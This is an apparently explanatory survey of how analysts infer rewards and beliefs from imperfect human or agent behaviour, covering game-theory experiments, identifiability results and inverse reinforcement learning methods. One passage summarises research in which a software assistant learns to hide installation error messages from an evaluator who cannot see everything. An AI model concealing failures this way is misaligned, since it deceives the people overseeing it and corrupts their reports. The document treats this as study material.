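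In complex situations, so many opponents departed from equilibrium that departing was also the more profitable reply, and participants who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium earned about as much as they would have by choosing at random. An analyst who treats equilibrium as the only competent choice would therefore misjudge a player who correctly expects others to reason poorly. The simple situations give better evidence of error because the equilibrium choice was, on average, the most profitable. Participants there looked up everything they needed and still made the less profitable choice 25% of the time at Caltech and 39% at UCLA.

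The participants' choices don't seem to reflect motives other than money. A taste for betting should produce too many bets, but participants departed from equilibrium about as often when it required betting as when it required refusing. A fixed taste worth a few cents should also have mattered less at higher stakes, but when 20 people played for five times as much money in a further session, neither their choices nor their looking changed significantly. Concern for the other player's payoff also seems unlikely. When participants knew the state, they could easily have given up money to make the outcome fairer, and they almost never did.

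The errors look more like limits on strategic reasoning, which economists often describe in levels. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the example above, a level-1 player expects player 2 to bet half the time in either state. Betting then seems worth 12.5, more than the sure 10, and the level-1 player has no reason to open player 2's boxes. To explain the bet, an analyst who assumed equilibrium reasoning would have to attribute to the player a taste for betting worth at least 2.5, if player 2 always bets in B.

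When Brocas and colleagues grouped participants by their looking and choices, three of the four groups roughly matched levels 1, 2 and 3. The fourth group, of 12 people, did not fit any level. They opened the necessary boxes in 92% of complex situations but chose the equilibrium action in only 21%. The researchers doubt that these people had worked out that equilibrium play would be unprofitable, partly because they did worse in the simple situations than the most strategic players and showed no sign of learning over the 40 rounds. Even a complete record of what this group looked at does not show why they chose as they did.

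Participants in this experiment received instructions, a short quiz and a practice round, but no other training in how to solve the game. With feedback alone, they both looked up what they needed and made the equilibrium choice somewhat more often in the last 20 rounds than in the first 20.

### Planning ahead in bargaining

Training made a much larger difference in an earlier bargaining experiment. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, had two players divide a sum of money that shrank each time they failed to agree. Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last round and working back to the first.

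For example, suppose the players take turns proposing how to divide \$5.00 in the first round, \$2.50 in the second and \$1.25 in the third. In the third round, player 1 could claim almost all of the \$1.25, because player 2 gets nothing by refusing. In the second round, player 2 would have to offer \$1.25 and could keep \$1.25. So in the first round, player 1 needs to offer only \$1.25 and can keep \$3.75. This holds if both players want only money and can do the calculation.

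Players offered each other an average of \$2.11. They may have wanted to be fair, feared that the other person would reject a low offer, or failed to do the calculation. To separate these explanations, Johnson and colleagues had players bargain with a computer that the players knew would follow the backward-induction strategy. The average offer fell to \$1.84, and then to \$1.22 after instruction in backward induction.

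Replacing people with a computer therefore lowered offers by 27 cents, and instruction lowered them by another 62. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the departure from equilibrium came mostly from limited computation and partly from fairness. An analyst who assumed perfect planning would attribute the whole gap between \$2.11 and \$1.25 to generosity or fear of rejection. In lecture slides titled *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, Crawford (2015) attributes the departure roughly equally to motives and cognition. The shares may depend on which cause one removes first, since people who can't calculate the equilibrium offer may offer an equal split instead.

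The 27 cents also mix the effects of people's rewards with the effects of their beliefs. Somebody who offers less to a computer may care about treating people fairly, or may care only about money and know that the computer won't reject an offer out of spite. Teaching people how to make the most money has a similar weakness, because it may also suggest to them that making money is the point of the exercise.

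The players had to open a box to see how much money each round offered. Crawford's *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory* (2001) describes this design and explains that people using backward induction should open the last round's box first and then work towards the first round. Trained players tended to do this. Untrained players often didn't, and those who came closer to this order also made choices closer to equilibrium. According to Crawford's later slides, about 10% of untrained players never opened the last round's box. The rest saw the amount from which the calculation starts, but many of them didn't open the boxes in an order that suggested they were using it.

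Johnson and colleagues describe the untrained players' searches as showing limited lookahead. Limited lookahead can make a selfish player look fair. In the example, suppose player 1 wants only money but looks just one round ahead, treating the second round as the last. Player 2 could claim the whole \$2.50 in that round, so player 1 offers \$2.50 now, half of the first \$5.00. A player who strongly prefers equal shares would make the same offer.

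Changing the amounts would tell these two players apart. If the second-round amount were \$2.00, the selfish player would offer \$2.00 and the fair one would still offer \$2.50. The boxes each player opens might also help, because the selfish player doesn't need the third amount and the fair player needs only the first.

Inferring people's reasons from their searches requires assumptions about how they look. Crawford identifies two that researchers commonly use. The first is that people have opened a box at least once if their decision depends on it, and the second is that they look at two numbers one after the other when a calculation combines them. Neither has to be true, since a player could open every box in any order, memorise the contents and then think. Under these assumptions, a player who looks back and forth between their own payoff and the other player's for the same outcome is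 probably comparing shares, while one who looks back and forth between the other player's payoffs is probably working out what that player will do.

Search data can also distinguish between rules that lead to the same choices. Crawford describes an experiment with simple games in which level-1 players, who average their possible payoffs, chose the same actions as optimists, who look only for the highest payoff. Adding the search data shifted the estimates towards level 1, because the level-1 predictions about searches explained more of what people did.

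Choices don't always reveal how far ahead someone plans. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Backward induction implies that the first player should take the larger share immediately. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, found that world-class chess players, who plan ahead for a living, almost never do this and behave much like students. They may expect the other player to pass, or may not mind sharing, so a failure to take immediately is weak evidence that someone can't plan. Levitt and colleagues consider the game poorly suited to testing backward induction and also used a race to 100, which they regard as a purer test.

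Television game shows offer choices with larger prizes. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in March 2026) examines more than 40 years of *The Price Is Right*. Contestants take turns, everyone can see what has happened so far, and backward induction gives the best strategy. An analyst has less reason here to doubt that contestants want to win. This makes the show useful for studying how people plan, but it also means the show does not test whether an analyst could recover an unknown reward.

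### Planners and rewards

The examples so far changed one part of the demonstrator's reasoning at a time. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an analyst could learn about rewards without assuming anything about how people reason.

Behaviour can be modelled in two parts. The reward $R$ is what the person wants, and the planner $p$ turns that reward into a policy $\pi$, including every bias and mistake. The analyst knows $\pi$ perfectly and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ that satisfy $p(R)=\pi$.

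Such a pair exists for every reward $R$, because we can define a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. The poker player may love money, hate money or care only about the colour of the chips, and for each of these rewards some planner produces a call. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, since the analyst already knows what they would do in every situation.

This would be a weak objection if the strange pairs were all complicated. Scientists routinely prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data, and an analyst could do the same with planners and rewards. So Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, written $K(p,R)$. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy:

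- a planner that always produces $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward $R_\pi$ of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward $-R_\pi$

These pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be. Given any pair that fits, a short program can apply the planner to the reward and recover the policy, so

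$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c_1.$$

Given the policy, another short program can build one of the strange pairs, for example

$$K(p_g,R_\pi)\le K(\pi)+c_2,$$

where $p_g$ is the planner that maximises immediate reward. Putting these together gives

$$K(p_g,R_\pi)\le K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$$

for every pair that fits. The constants are small if the programming language can express basic operations briefly. (In a language designed to give the true pair a one-symbol name, they could be enormous, but then the analyst would need to know the answer before choosing the language.)

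Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a pair most people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the policy alone. It has to specify how biased the person is in every situation, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they would pay for chocolate and for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. If the brain forms beliefs and weighs them against values, the shortest program for the policy might do the same, and the reasonable pair might be only slightly more complex than the policy.

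Even so, the analyst could not tell from simplicity whether the player wants something or wants to avoid it. For any pair $(p,R)$ that fits, define $-p$ as the planner that does with each reward what $p$ does with its negative. Then $(-p,-R)$ also fits and is only slightly more complex, because it adds two minus signs. For example, a record that fits a player who wants money and pursues it fairly well also fits a player who hates money and is very bad at avoiding it.

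Penalising programs for long running times does not remove the problem, and neither does requiring only the planner or only the reward to be simple. If every reward remains possible, then for any policy a machine follows on the person's behalf, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward.

### What a complete record changes

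The argument is stated for a person who can see the current state, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that it also covers partial observability, because the state can include the whole history. Each step still works when the observation record $h$ replaces the state. The planner then includes everything between the record and the action: the prior, memory, expertise, inference and planning.

A complete record rules out missing observations, such as the doctors' blood pressure readings, as the reason for a puzzling choice. The reason must then lie in the planner or the reward.

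The analyst can also require the demonstrator to maximise expected reward under some belief. This excludes planners that deliberately choose the worst action, but it still allows opposite rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which Alice has three kings and two tens. Only a hand with the other two tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, from the probabilities of the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. In both cases she has seen the same cards and behaviour, and calling maximises her expected reward.

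In the crossing example, the opposite reward fits a whole pattern of behaviour. The usual driver starts braking when the likelihood ratio reaches 10. A second driver has a 1% prior, reads every cue backwards (an evidence weight of −1), and enjoys both needless stops and hitting pedestrians. When the cues of a crossing are strong, this driver thinks that nobody will cross and brakes to enjoy a needless stop. When the cues are weak, the driver thinks a crossing is more likely and carries on. This driver also starts braking at a likelihood ratio of exactly 10 if hitting someone is worth 990 times as much to them as a needless stop.

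The record is consistent with this account, although nobody would believe it. The assumption that evidence moves people's beliefs in the right direction rules it out.

### Assumptions that could choose between the pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They do not conclude that inferring rewards is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of these assumptions, combined with enough data, would settle the rest.

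Suppose only that evidence weights are positive. Then a driver who brakes on overwhelming evidence that somebody is crossing must prefer braking when somebody crosses, although the strength of that preference is still unknown.

Stronger assumptions are harder to justify. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people disagree about which answer to a well-known choice problem is rational. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. An analyst who assumes one group's view of what counts as a reasonable mistake will therefore infer rewards that partly reflect that view.

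Another approach is to explain biases as a sensible use of limited time and attention. This would favour planners that save effort over planners that fail for no reason. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult to apply, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The betting experiment also gives a reason to doubt this explanation. If participants had skipped boxes to save effort, they should have looked at more when offered five times the money, and they didn't. Brocas and colleagues think it more likely that the participants had reached the limit of their ability.

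An analyst could instead examine the process that produces a choice. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this requires knowing that a variable named after Bob's behaviour really represents it, and nobody can read such labels in a brain. If Alice spent most of her time looking at Bob, a record of her gaze might suggest that she relied on his behaviour. That inference assumes that people look mainly at the evidence they rely on, which is again an assumption about the planner.

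Requiring the same planner for many tasks or people rules out some planner-reward pairs but not others. Suppose two people have different policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. A planner that always produces $\pi_1$ can't also produce $\pi_2$, so the requirement excludes the pair with zero reward. But the planner that maximises immediate reward still fits both people, using the rewards $R_{\pi_1}$ and $R_{\pi_2}$, which then account for all the differences between them.

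Tasks with known rewards usually exclude this pair too, because people often give up something now to gain more later. But if a planner can be any function, an analyst can't tell from what it does with one reward what it will do with another. The analyst therefore has to assume that a few stable quantities describe the planner, such as an evidence weight and a planning depth. The analyst could then use the two-stage method from the previous section, measuring these quantities in a game played for money and then inferring what the same person wants elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention an anonymous 2019 submission that learns the planner itself, starting by assuming that people are nearly rational apart from random errors.

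The experiments suggest that these quantities vary with the task. Participants in the betting game almost never made a mistake when they knew the state, but often did when they had to reason about somebody else. Brocas and colleagues doubt that a single level of random error could fit both results, and suggest that harder problems may make people's choices less precise. In *The Path to Equilibrium in Sequential and Simultaneous Games*, Brocas, Carrillo and Sachdeva (2016) gave people games with the same equilibrium actions in two forms, with players moving either in turn or all at once. People chose the equilibrium action more often when they moved in turn, especially in the more complex games. An analyst who measured planning depth in the turn-taking version and applied it to the simultaneous one would overestimate how far ahead players planned, and would have to attribute the extra departures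 from equilibrium to rewards that the players may not have had.

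## How wide the range of possible rewards remains

Not knowing a driver's prior and not knowing their evidence weight each widen the range of rewards that fit their braking, and the two effects multiply. In the crossing example, the driver starts to brake when the likelihood ratio of the cues reaches 10. For a driver with evidence weight $w$, the believed odds at that point are the prior odds times $10^w$, so

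$$\frac{L}{c}=\frac{1}{\text{prior odds}\times 10^{w}}.$$

The table gives the cost ratios of nine drivers who all brake at exactly the same moments.

| Prior probability of crossing | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 31.3 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 316 | 99.9 | 10.0 |

The highest ratio is about 3,500 times the lowest. The prior contributes a factor of 111 and the weight a factor of 32. The driver with a ratio of 0.09 expects many crossings and over-reacts to cues, but brakes only when they are 92% sure that somebody will cross. The driver with a ratio of 316 expects almost no crossings and under-reacts to cues, but brakes when they believe the chance of a crossing is just 0.3%.

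This range comes from a toy model and doesn't estimate how much real drivers vary. It also depends on the limits chosen for the prior and the weight. With priors from 0.5% to 2% and weights from 0.8 to 1.2, the cost ratio runs only from 3.1 to 31.5, a factor of 10. Forgetting would widen the range. If the driver with the highest ratio had also forgotten half the evidence, that driver's ratio would be 562.

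The cost ratio reaches its extreme values only when the same driver has both an extreme prior and an extreme weight. If an analyst treats every weight from 0.5 to 2 as equally likely, does the same for the logarithm of the prior odds, and assumes that the two are independent, the middle 90% of cost ratios runs from 0.32 to 88, a factor of about 270. This narrower range comes from the analyst's assumptions, which more recordings of the same braking could not correct.

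### What the record contributes

Suppose the analyst knows when the driver began to brake but has no record of what the driver perceived. The analyst can then say only that the cues had a likelihood ratio between 1 and 10.

| | Cue strength somewhere from 1 to 10 | Cue strength recorded as 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief rule unknown | 0.09 to 999 (a factor of 11,100) | 0.09 to 316 (a factor of 3,500) |
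| Belief rule known (1% prior, weight of 1) | 9.9 to 99 (a factor of 10) | 9.9 |

If the analyst knows the belief rule, the record narrows a tenfold range to a single value. Otherwise it narrows the range by a factor of only about 3, because the driver may have made little use of the cues they perceived. The highest ratios belong to drivers with a weight of 0.5. For these drivers, a likelihood ratio of 10 instead of 1 changes the believed odds by a factor of only $\sqrt{10}$.

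Here, an analyst who knows the belief rule but lacks the record faces a much smaller range of possible rewards than one who has the record but doesn't know the rule. This would not be true in every case. If the cues could have had any strength from 1 to 10,000, an analyst who knew the rule but lacked the record would face a range whose largest value is 10,000 times its smallest.

### Copying the driver and making new decisions

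A car that receives the same cues as the driver and copies the threshold of 10 needs no cost ratio, so the width of the range doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about imitation: the inferred preferences needn't match the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help to reproduce the behaviour. (The car will reproduce the driver's mistakes too.)

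Predicting what people will do in changed circumstances is harder. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of economic forecasting. People's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a pattern fitted to their old behaviour may fail after a change of policy, and a forecaster needs to know the rewards behind it.

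The manufacturer has a similar problem if the car makes its own estimates. Suppose the car estimates a 2% chance that a pedestrian will cross, and its estimates are calibrated, so 2% of such pedestrians do cross. The odds are 1 to 49, so the car should brake only if the cost ratio exceeds 49. The range from 0.09 to 316 includes ratios above and below 49, so it doesn't determine whether the car should brake.

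The wide range still settles some decisions. The car should brake at every cost ratio in the range if its estimate is above 92%, and carry on at every ratio if its estimate is below 0.3%. The analyst might also assume that failing to brake for somebody who crosses is at least as bad as stopping needlessly. This raises the bottom of the range to 1 and lowers the 92% to 50%, but it doesn't help with a pedestrian at 2%. The narrower range from 3.1 to 31.5 settles that case because all of it lies below the break-even ratio of 49. An even narrower range, from 45 to 55, would not settle it, although the wrong choice would then be only slightly worse than the right one.

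An engineer who can't narrow the range might choose the action with the smaller worst-case regret, meaning the most it could lose compared with the other action. If the engineer sets the cost of a needless stop, $c$, to 1, then at 2%, braking wrongly loses at most 0.98 and carrying on wrongly loses up to 5.3, so the car should brake. But behaviour doesn't fix the scale of a reward, so the engineer could also set $L$ to 1. Braking wrongly then loses up to 10.9 and carrying on wrongly at most 0.017, so the car should carry on. Rescaling a single reward doesn't change which action is best, but here it changes which candidate reward has the most influence on the choice.

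### Predictions that survive

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions an analyst can make without knowing the full reward. They study people and firms who choose repeatedly among a few options and plan ahead. The analyst can make a prediction about changed circumstances if every reward that fits the observed choices leads to it.

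Predictions still hold when the change adds a known amount to the reward for an action or removes an action. They generally don't hold when the change alters what actions lead to, gives one group the rewards of another, or changes part of the reward by a percentage. For example, suppose an analyst wrongly assumes that a firm has no fixed costs. Staying in the market then looks very profitable, so the analyst must also assume high entry costs to explain why more firms don't enter. The analyst will therefore overestimate the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs.

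The softmax planner from the section on expertise shows why added amounts are different. There the analyst could choose the state values $V$ freely, and each choice gave a different reward that fitted the policy. Now add a known amount $\Delta(s,a)$ to the reward, and let $g(s)$ be the resulting increase in the value of state $s$. Substituting the new reward into the planner's equations gives

$$g(s)=\tau\log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s,a,s')\,g(s')}{\tau}\right).$$

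The unknown $V$ has cancelled out, so the analyst can predict the new choice probabilities from $g$, the old probabilities, the added amount and the believed transition probabilities $\tilde T$, without knowing which reward is right. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues can treat $\tilde T$ as known because they assume rational expectations. If the analyst doesn't know what people expect, even this prediction can fail.

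In a single choice there is no future to predict, so $\tilde T$ drops out as well. If a softmax driver brakes half the time when the likelihood ratio is 10, subtracting an amount equal to the temperature from the reward for every stop would lower this to 27%, whatever the driver believes about the pedestrian.

A fine for failing to brake when somebody crosses is different, because the driver weights it by the believed chance of a crossing. Suppose the fine is five times the temperature. Priors of 10%, 1% and 0.1% went with believed chances of 53%, 9.2% and 1%, so the driver will now brake 93%, 61% or 51% of the time, respectively. The analyst therefore can't predict the effect of the fine without knowing the prior.

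Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues also compared two models of how American farmers decide whether to plant crops. One set some of the costs of switching land between uses to zero, and the other estimated them using land prices. Both models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in the returns from crops, but they predicted opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, which would resemble a tax on fertiliser.

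When a prediction differs across the admissible rewards, the analyst can still report its highest and lowest possible values. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) compute these bounds in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They start from mild restrictions, such as positive entry costs, and see how much each further assumption narrows the interval.

They applied this to an earlier study of export subsidies, which had found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising entry costs gave the lowest. The ranking held under weaker assumptions than the study's, but only if a firm's scrap value, the amount it recovers when it stops exporting, is the same in all circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidising entry costs could give the highest return.

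### Measuring the distance between rewards

The cost ratio makes it easy to measure how far apart two rewards are, but most rewards contain many numbers. Skalse and Abate take the set of all rewards that would produce the same behaviour and measure the distance between the two that differ most, which they call the diameter of the set.

This measure of the distance between two rewards ignores differences that don't affect how they rank policies. It removes potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among possible next states, rescales each reward to a standard length, and takes half the remaining distance between them. The result runs from 0, where the two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. If it is small, a policy that is optimal for one reward will lose little under the other, compared with the gap between the best and worst policies.

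In a one-step version of the crossing example where the driver can see whether the pedestrian will cross, the cost ratios of 0.09 and 316 are about 0.67 apart on this scale. But 9.9 and 99.9 are only about 0.05 apart, even though they lead to opposite actions when the car estimates a 2% chance that the pedestrian will cross. If the true ratio is 99.9, carrying on at 2% has about twice the expected cost of braking. The distance is small because that loss is small compared with the gap between a car that always acts rightly and one that always acts wrongly. A manufacturer that cares about this decision needs to check it directly.

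For softmax demonstrators whose temperature and beliefs about consequences are known, the diameter is 0 if the analyst uses the reward in the environment where it was learned. Any change in the transition probabilities, even in one state, raises the diameter to 1, the largest possible value. A change in the discount factor does the same if actions affect what happens next.

For example, suppose an action leads to the left or the right door with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching the left door and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching the right makes no difference to the demonstrator. But if the probability of going left is only slightly higher in the new environment, at 51%, the same adjustment adds 20 to the action's expected reward. A larger adjustment could outweigh everything else in the reward.

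A demonstrator with mistaken beliefs creates this problem even when the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate show that if the analyst assumes the real transition probabilities but the demonstrator planned with different ones, standard methods can't guarantee a reward with even the right optimal policies. This result applies to the learner driver who misjudges the car's stopping distance. A wrong assumption about the softmax temperature does much less harm, because it only rescales the reward.

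These results describe the worst case over all possible rewards, so they don't imply that every slightly wrong belief rule produces a badly wrong reward. In the crossing example, an analyst who overestimates the prior odds by 10% underestimates the cost ratio by about 9%. The error stays small because this reward has only one unknown number, so it can't be changed by adding and subtracting thousands at different doors.

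### Feasible reward sets

Instead of specifying the demonstrator's mistakes, an analyst can limit how much reward those mistakes lose. Researchers call the set of all rewards that fit a demonstrator's behaviour the feasible reward set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers several imperfect demonstrators who share one true reward, each with a declared limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The analyst rules out every reward under which any demonstrator would have fallen short by more than their limit, and keeps the rest.

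Suppose one driver brakes at a likelihood ratio of 10 and another at 40. If both have a correct 1% prior and read cues correctly, braking at these points is optimal only if the cost ratio is 9.9 for the first driver and about 2.5 for the second, so no single ratio makes both optimal. If the analyst allows each driver some loss, a range of cost ratios fits each driver, and the two ranges can overlap.

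Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues show that the set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below $\alpha/N$, where $N$ is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of discounted time that the new one spends outside those pairs. If $N$ is 50 and $\alpha$ is 10%, the guarantee holds for limits below 0.002, on a scale where the rewards for all state-action pairs add up to 1. With the right coverage, the set can shrink to rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator came close to that policy.

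This avoids having to model each person's beliefs, because a driver who misreads cues counts as an imperfect driver. But the analyst still has to set the limits, and the guarantees hold only if those limits don't exclude the true reward. How much a driver loses by misreading a cue depends on how bad it is to fail to brake for a pedestrian, which is what the analyst wants to find out. Generous limits are less likely to exclude the true reward but keep more of the other rewards. A reward that is the same everywhere always remains in the set, and Kim and colleagues need further criteria to avoid choosing it.

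### Known beliefs can still leave a reward open

Knowing the belief rule gave a single cost ratio in the crossing example, but it doesn't always settle the reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators rather than demonstrators. Without seeing everything an AI system did, the evaluators compare two records of its behaviour and choose the one they judge better. A program then infers what they value from their choices.

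Let $G$ be the value of each possible sequence of events, and let $\mathbf B$ be a table of the evaluator's beliefs that gives the probability of each sequence given each record. The evaluator values each record at its expected value, given by $\mathbf B G$, and usually prefers the record with the higher value when comparing two. Unlimited comparisons determine $\mathbf B G$ up to a constant. If $G'$ is a set of values with $\mathbf B G'=0$, the evaluator would make the same choices with $G+G'$ as with $G$. The remaining ambiguity consists of every such $G'$ that could arise from adding up rewards over time.

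In one of their examples, a software assistant installs a program and can hide any error messages. A successful installation looks the same whether or not it hides them. Suppose the evaluator sees a success and thinks there is an even chance that errors were hidden. If a success with nothing hidden is worth 6 to the evaluator and one with hidden errors is worth 4, the record is worth 5 on average. The average is also 5 if a success with nothing hidden is worth 0 and one with hidden errors is worth 10. An assistant trained on this second pair of values would learn to hide errors, even though the program that inferred them had exact information about the evaluator's beliefs.

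The ambiguity disappears in another example, where the assistant can install a program silently or with a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Here too, some changes to $G$ would leave every comparison the same, but no reward that adds up over time could produce those changes.

Lang and colleagues tested two settings of each example with a simulated evaluator. A learner that assumed the evaluator saw everything never found the best policy. One that used the evaluator's real beliefs found it in three of the four settings, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained in that setting. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

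A demonstrator can leave the same kind of gap. Suppose the driver can't tell children from adults at dusk but believes that 10% of the people who cross are children. Even if the analyst knows all the driver's beliefs, the braking reveals only an average loss of $9.9c$. The driver may assign that loss to everyone, or $c$ to an adult and $90c$ to a child. Because this ambiguity exists under the driver's true belief rule, it isn't part of the residual ambiguity. It doesn't affect a car that copies the driver, but a car that can recognise a child would need to know which losses the driver assigns.

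## Fitting beliefs and rewards together

An engineer usually needs a single cost ratio, not a range from 0.09 to 316. Programs that infer rewards can get a single answer either by calculating the demonstrator's beliefs first and then searching for a reward, or by estimating both from the same choices.

### Calculating the beliefs first

Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, calculate the beliefs first, as does the later version of their method, *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*. The analyst supplies the transition and observation probabilities, and Bayes' rule turns the record into a belief $b_i$ at each step $i$. The program then looks for a reward $R$ and a policy that earns as much as the $N$ demonstrations appear to have earned on average, which is

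$$\bar R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}\;\sum_i \gamma^i\sum_s b_i(s)\,R(s,a_i).$$

Many rewards and policies meet this condition, so the program picks the most random policy that meets it. The analyst can also impose a rule written in formal logic, such as never leaving the road on the way to a target and back. The rule helps when there are few demonstrations, but it doesn't correct the beliefs.

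Any error in the beliefs enters the formula directly. Suppose a driver carries on past 100 pedestrians, and a correct Bayesian would give each of them a 5% chance of crossing. The formula counts five expected failures to brake for somebody crossing. If the driver really thought the chance was 0.5% each time, they expected only half a failure. Carrying on at 5% implies a cost ratio below 19, while carrying on at 0.5% implies only that it is below 199.

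*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives an upper bound on this kind of error for a related problem, in which people compare examples of behaviour instead of demonstrating it. The part of the bound that comes from mistaken beliefs shrinks with the square root of the belief error, so reducing the belief error by a factor of 100 reduces that part by a factor of 10.

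Researchers still use this approach. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents, first estimates the agents' beliefs from their behaviour and then infers their rewards given those beliefs. It leaves joint inference of beliefs and rewards to future work.

### Deciding what to fix and what to learn

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, offer a general framework for these choices. They model a demonstrator as a recognition policy, which turns observations into beliefs, and a decision policy, which turns beliefs into actions. Either can depart from the ideal, so the framework allows for biased updating as well as poor decisions. The analyst then chooses which parameters to fix in advance and which to learn from the data.

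Jarrett and colleagues accept the conclusion of the argument about planners and rewards, that an analyst must make some assumptions to learn anything useful. But they think most IRL assumes too much by treating the demonstrator as perfectly rational.

The answer can depend on what the analyst fixes. In the crossing example, one analyst might fix the prior and learn the cost ratio, while another might fix a high cost ratio and report that the same driver is too optimistic about pedestrians.

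### Inverse rational control

Inverse rational control learns the reward and the beliefs at the same time. It assumes that the demonstrator makes the best choices according to their own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, developed it for tasks with a limited number of states, and Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended it to continuous movement. The later version works as follows:

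1. Define a family of POMDPs that share a structure but differ in their parameters $\theta$. Some parameters set the rewards, some set how the world changes, and some set how observations depend on the state.
2. Find the best policy for the whole family. Daptardar and colleagues train a neural network that takes both a belief and a value of $\theta$ as inputs, so they don't have to solve the task again for every new guess.
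3. Guess a value of $\theta$, and reconstruct the demonstrator's beliefs by running Bayes' rule with the transition and observation probabilities in that guess.
4. Work out how probable the demonstrator's actions would be given those beliefs, adjust $\theta$ to make them more probable, and go back to step 3.

If the observation record $h_t$ is complete and the belief update involves no randomness, the quantity to maximise is

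$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_t \log \pi\big(a_t \mid b_t(h_t;\theta);\,\theta\big).$$

The parameters appear in both the belief $b_t$ and the policy $\pi$, so a change in the reward can offset a change in the beliefs.

In the firefly task, the record is not complete. The experimenter knows what was on the screen, but noise in the player's nervous system alters what the player perceives. Daptardar and colleagues fill in the most probable observation at each moment. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in a later paper with the same title, instead draw 50 possible sequences of observations and average over them. They then maximise

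$$\sum_{l}\sum_t\Big[\log O\big(o_t^{(l)}\mid s_t;\theta\big)+\log \pi\big(a_t\mid b_t^{(l)};\theta\big)\Big],$$

where $l$ numbers the sequences. A complete record makes this guesswork unnecessary and removes the first term. All the parameters in $\theta$ remain unknown.

Wu and colleagues studied a task in which the experimenter sees every observation. They still couldn't calculate the agent's beliefs exactly, because they allowed those beliefs to drift slightly at random, so they had to estimate how probable each belief was at each step.

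Kwon and colleagues' model also assumes that players know how noisy their own observations are, since the same parameters determine both the actual noise and the player's estimate of it. The model therefore can't represent a player who overrates their own eyesight, much as the model of X-ray reading couldn't represent a radiologist who misjudges their own skill.

### Tests on simulated agents

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated animal that collects food from two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a colour on each box gives an unreliable sign of whether there is food inside. The animal gains a reward of 1 for food, and loses 0.3 for pressing a button to open a box and 0.2 for each step of travel. The researchers gave the animal mistaken beliefs. For instance, it believed that food appeared in the first box, when empty, with probability 0.2 per time step, but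 the true probability was 0.15.

This task avoids the exact trade-off between priors and rewards for the same reason the two doors in Tiger do. Food gives the same reward from either box, and pressing a button carries the same penalty whether or not there is food inside.

Errors in the estimated beliefs and rewards can still partly offset each other. An animal that thinks food is plentiful should open the boxes more often, unless pressing the button has a higher cost for it. After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the true values but not exact. Wu and colleagues describe a mismatch of this kind, in which food appears at a higher rate and disappears at a lower one, and pressing the button has a higher cost. They seem to mean the estimated animal, since they had set the original animal to believe that food disappears twice as fast as it does. They expect more data to reduce such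 errors.

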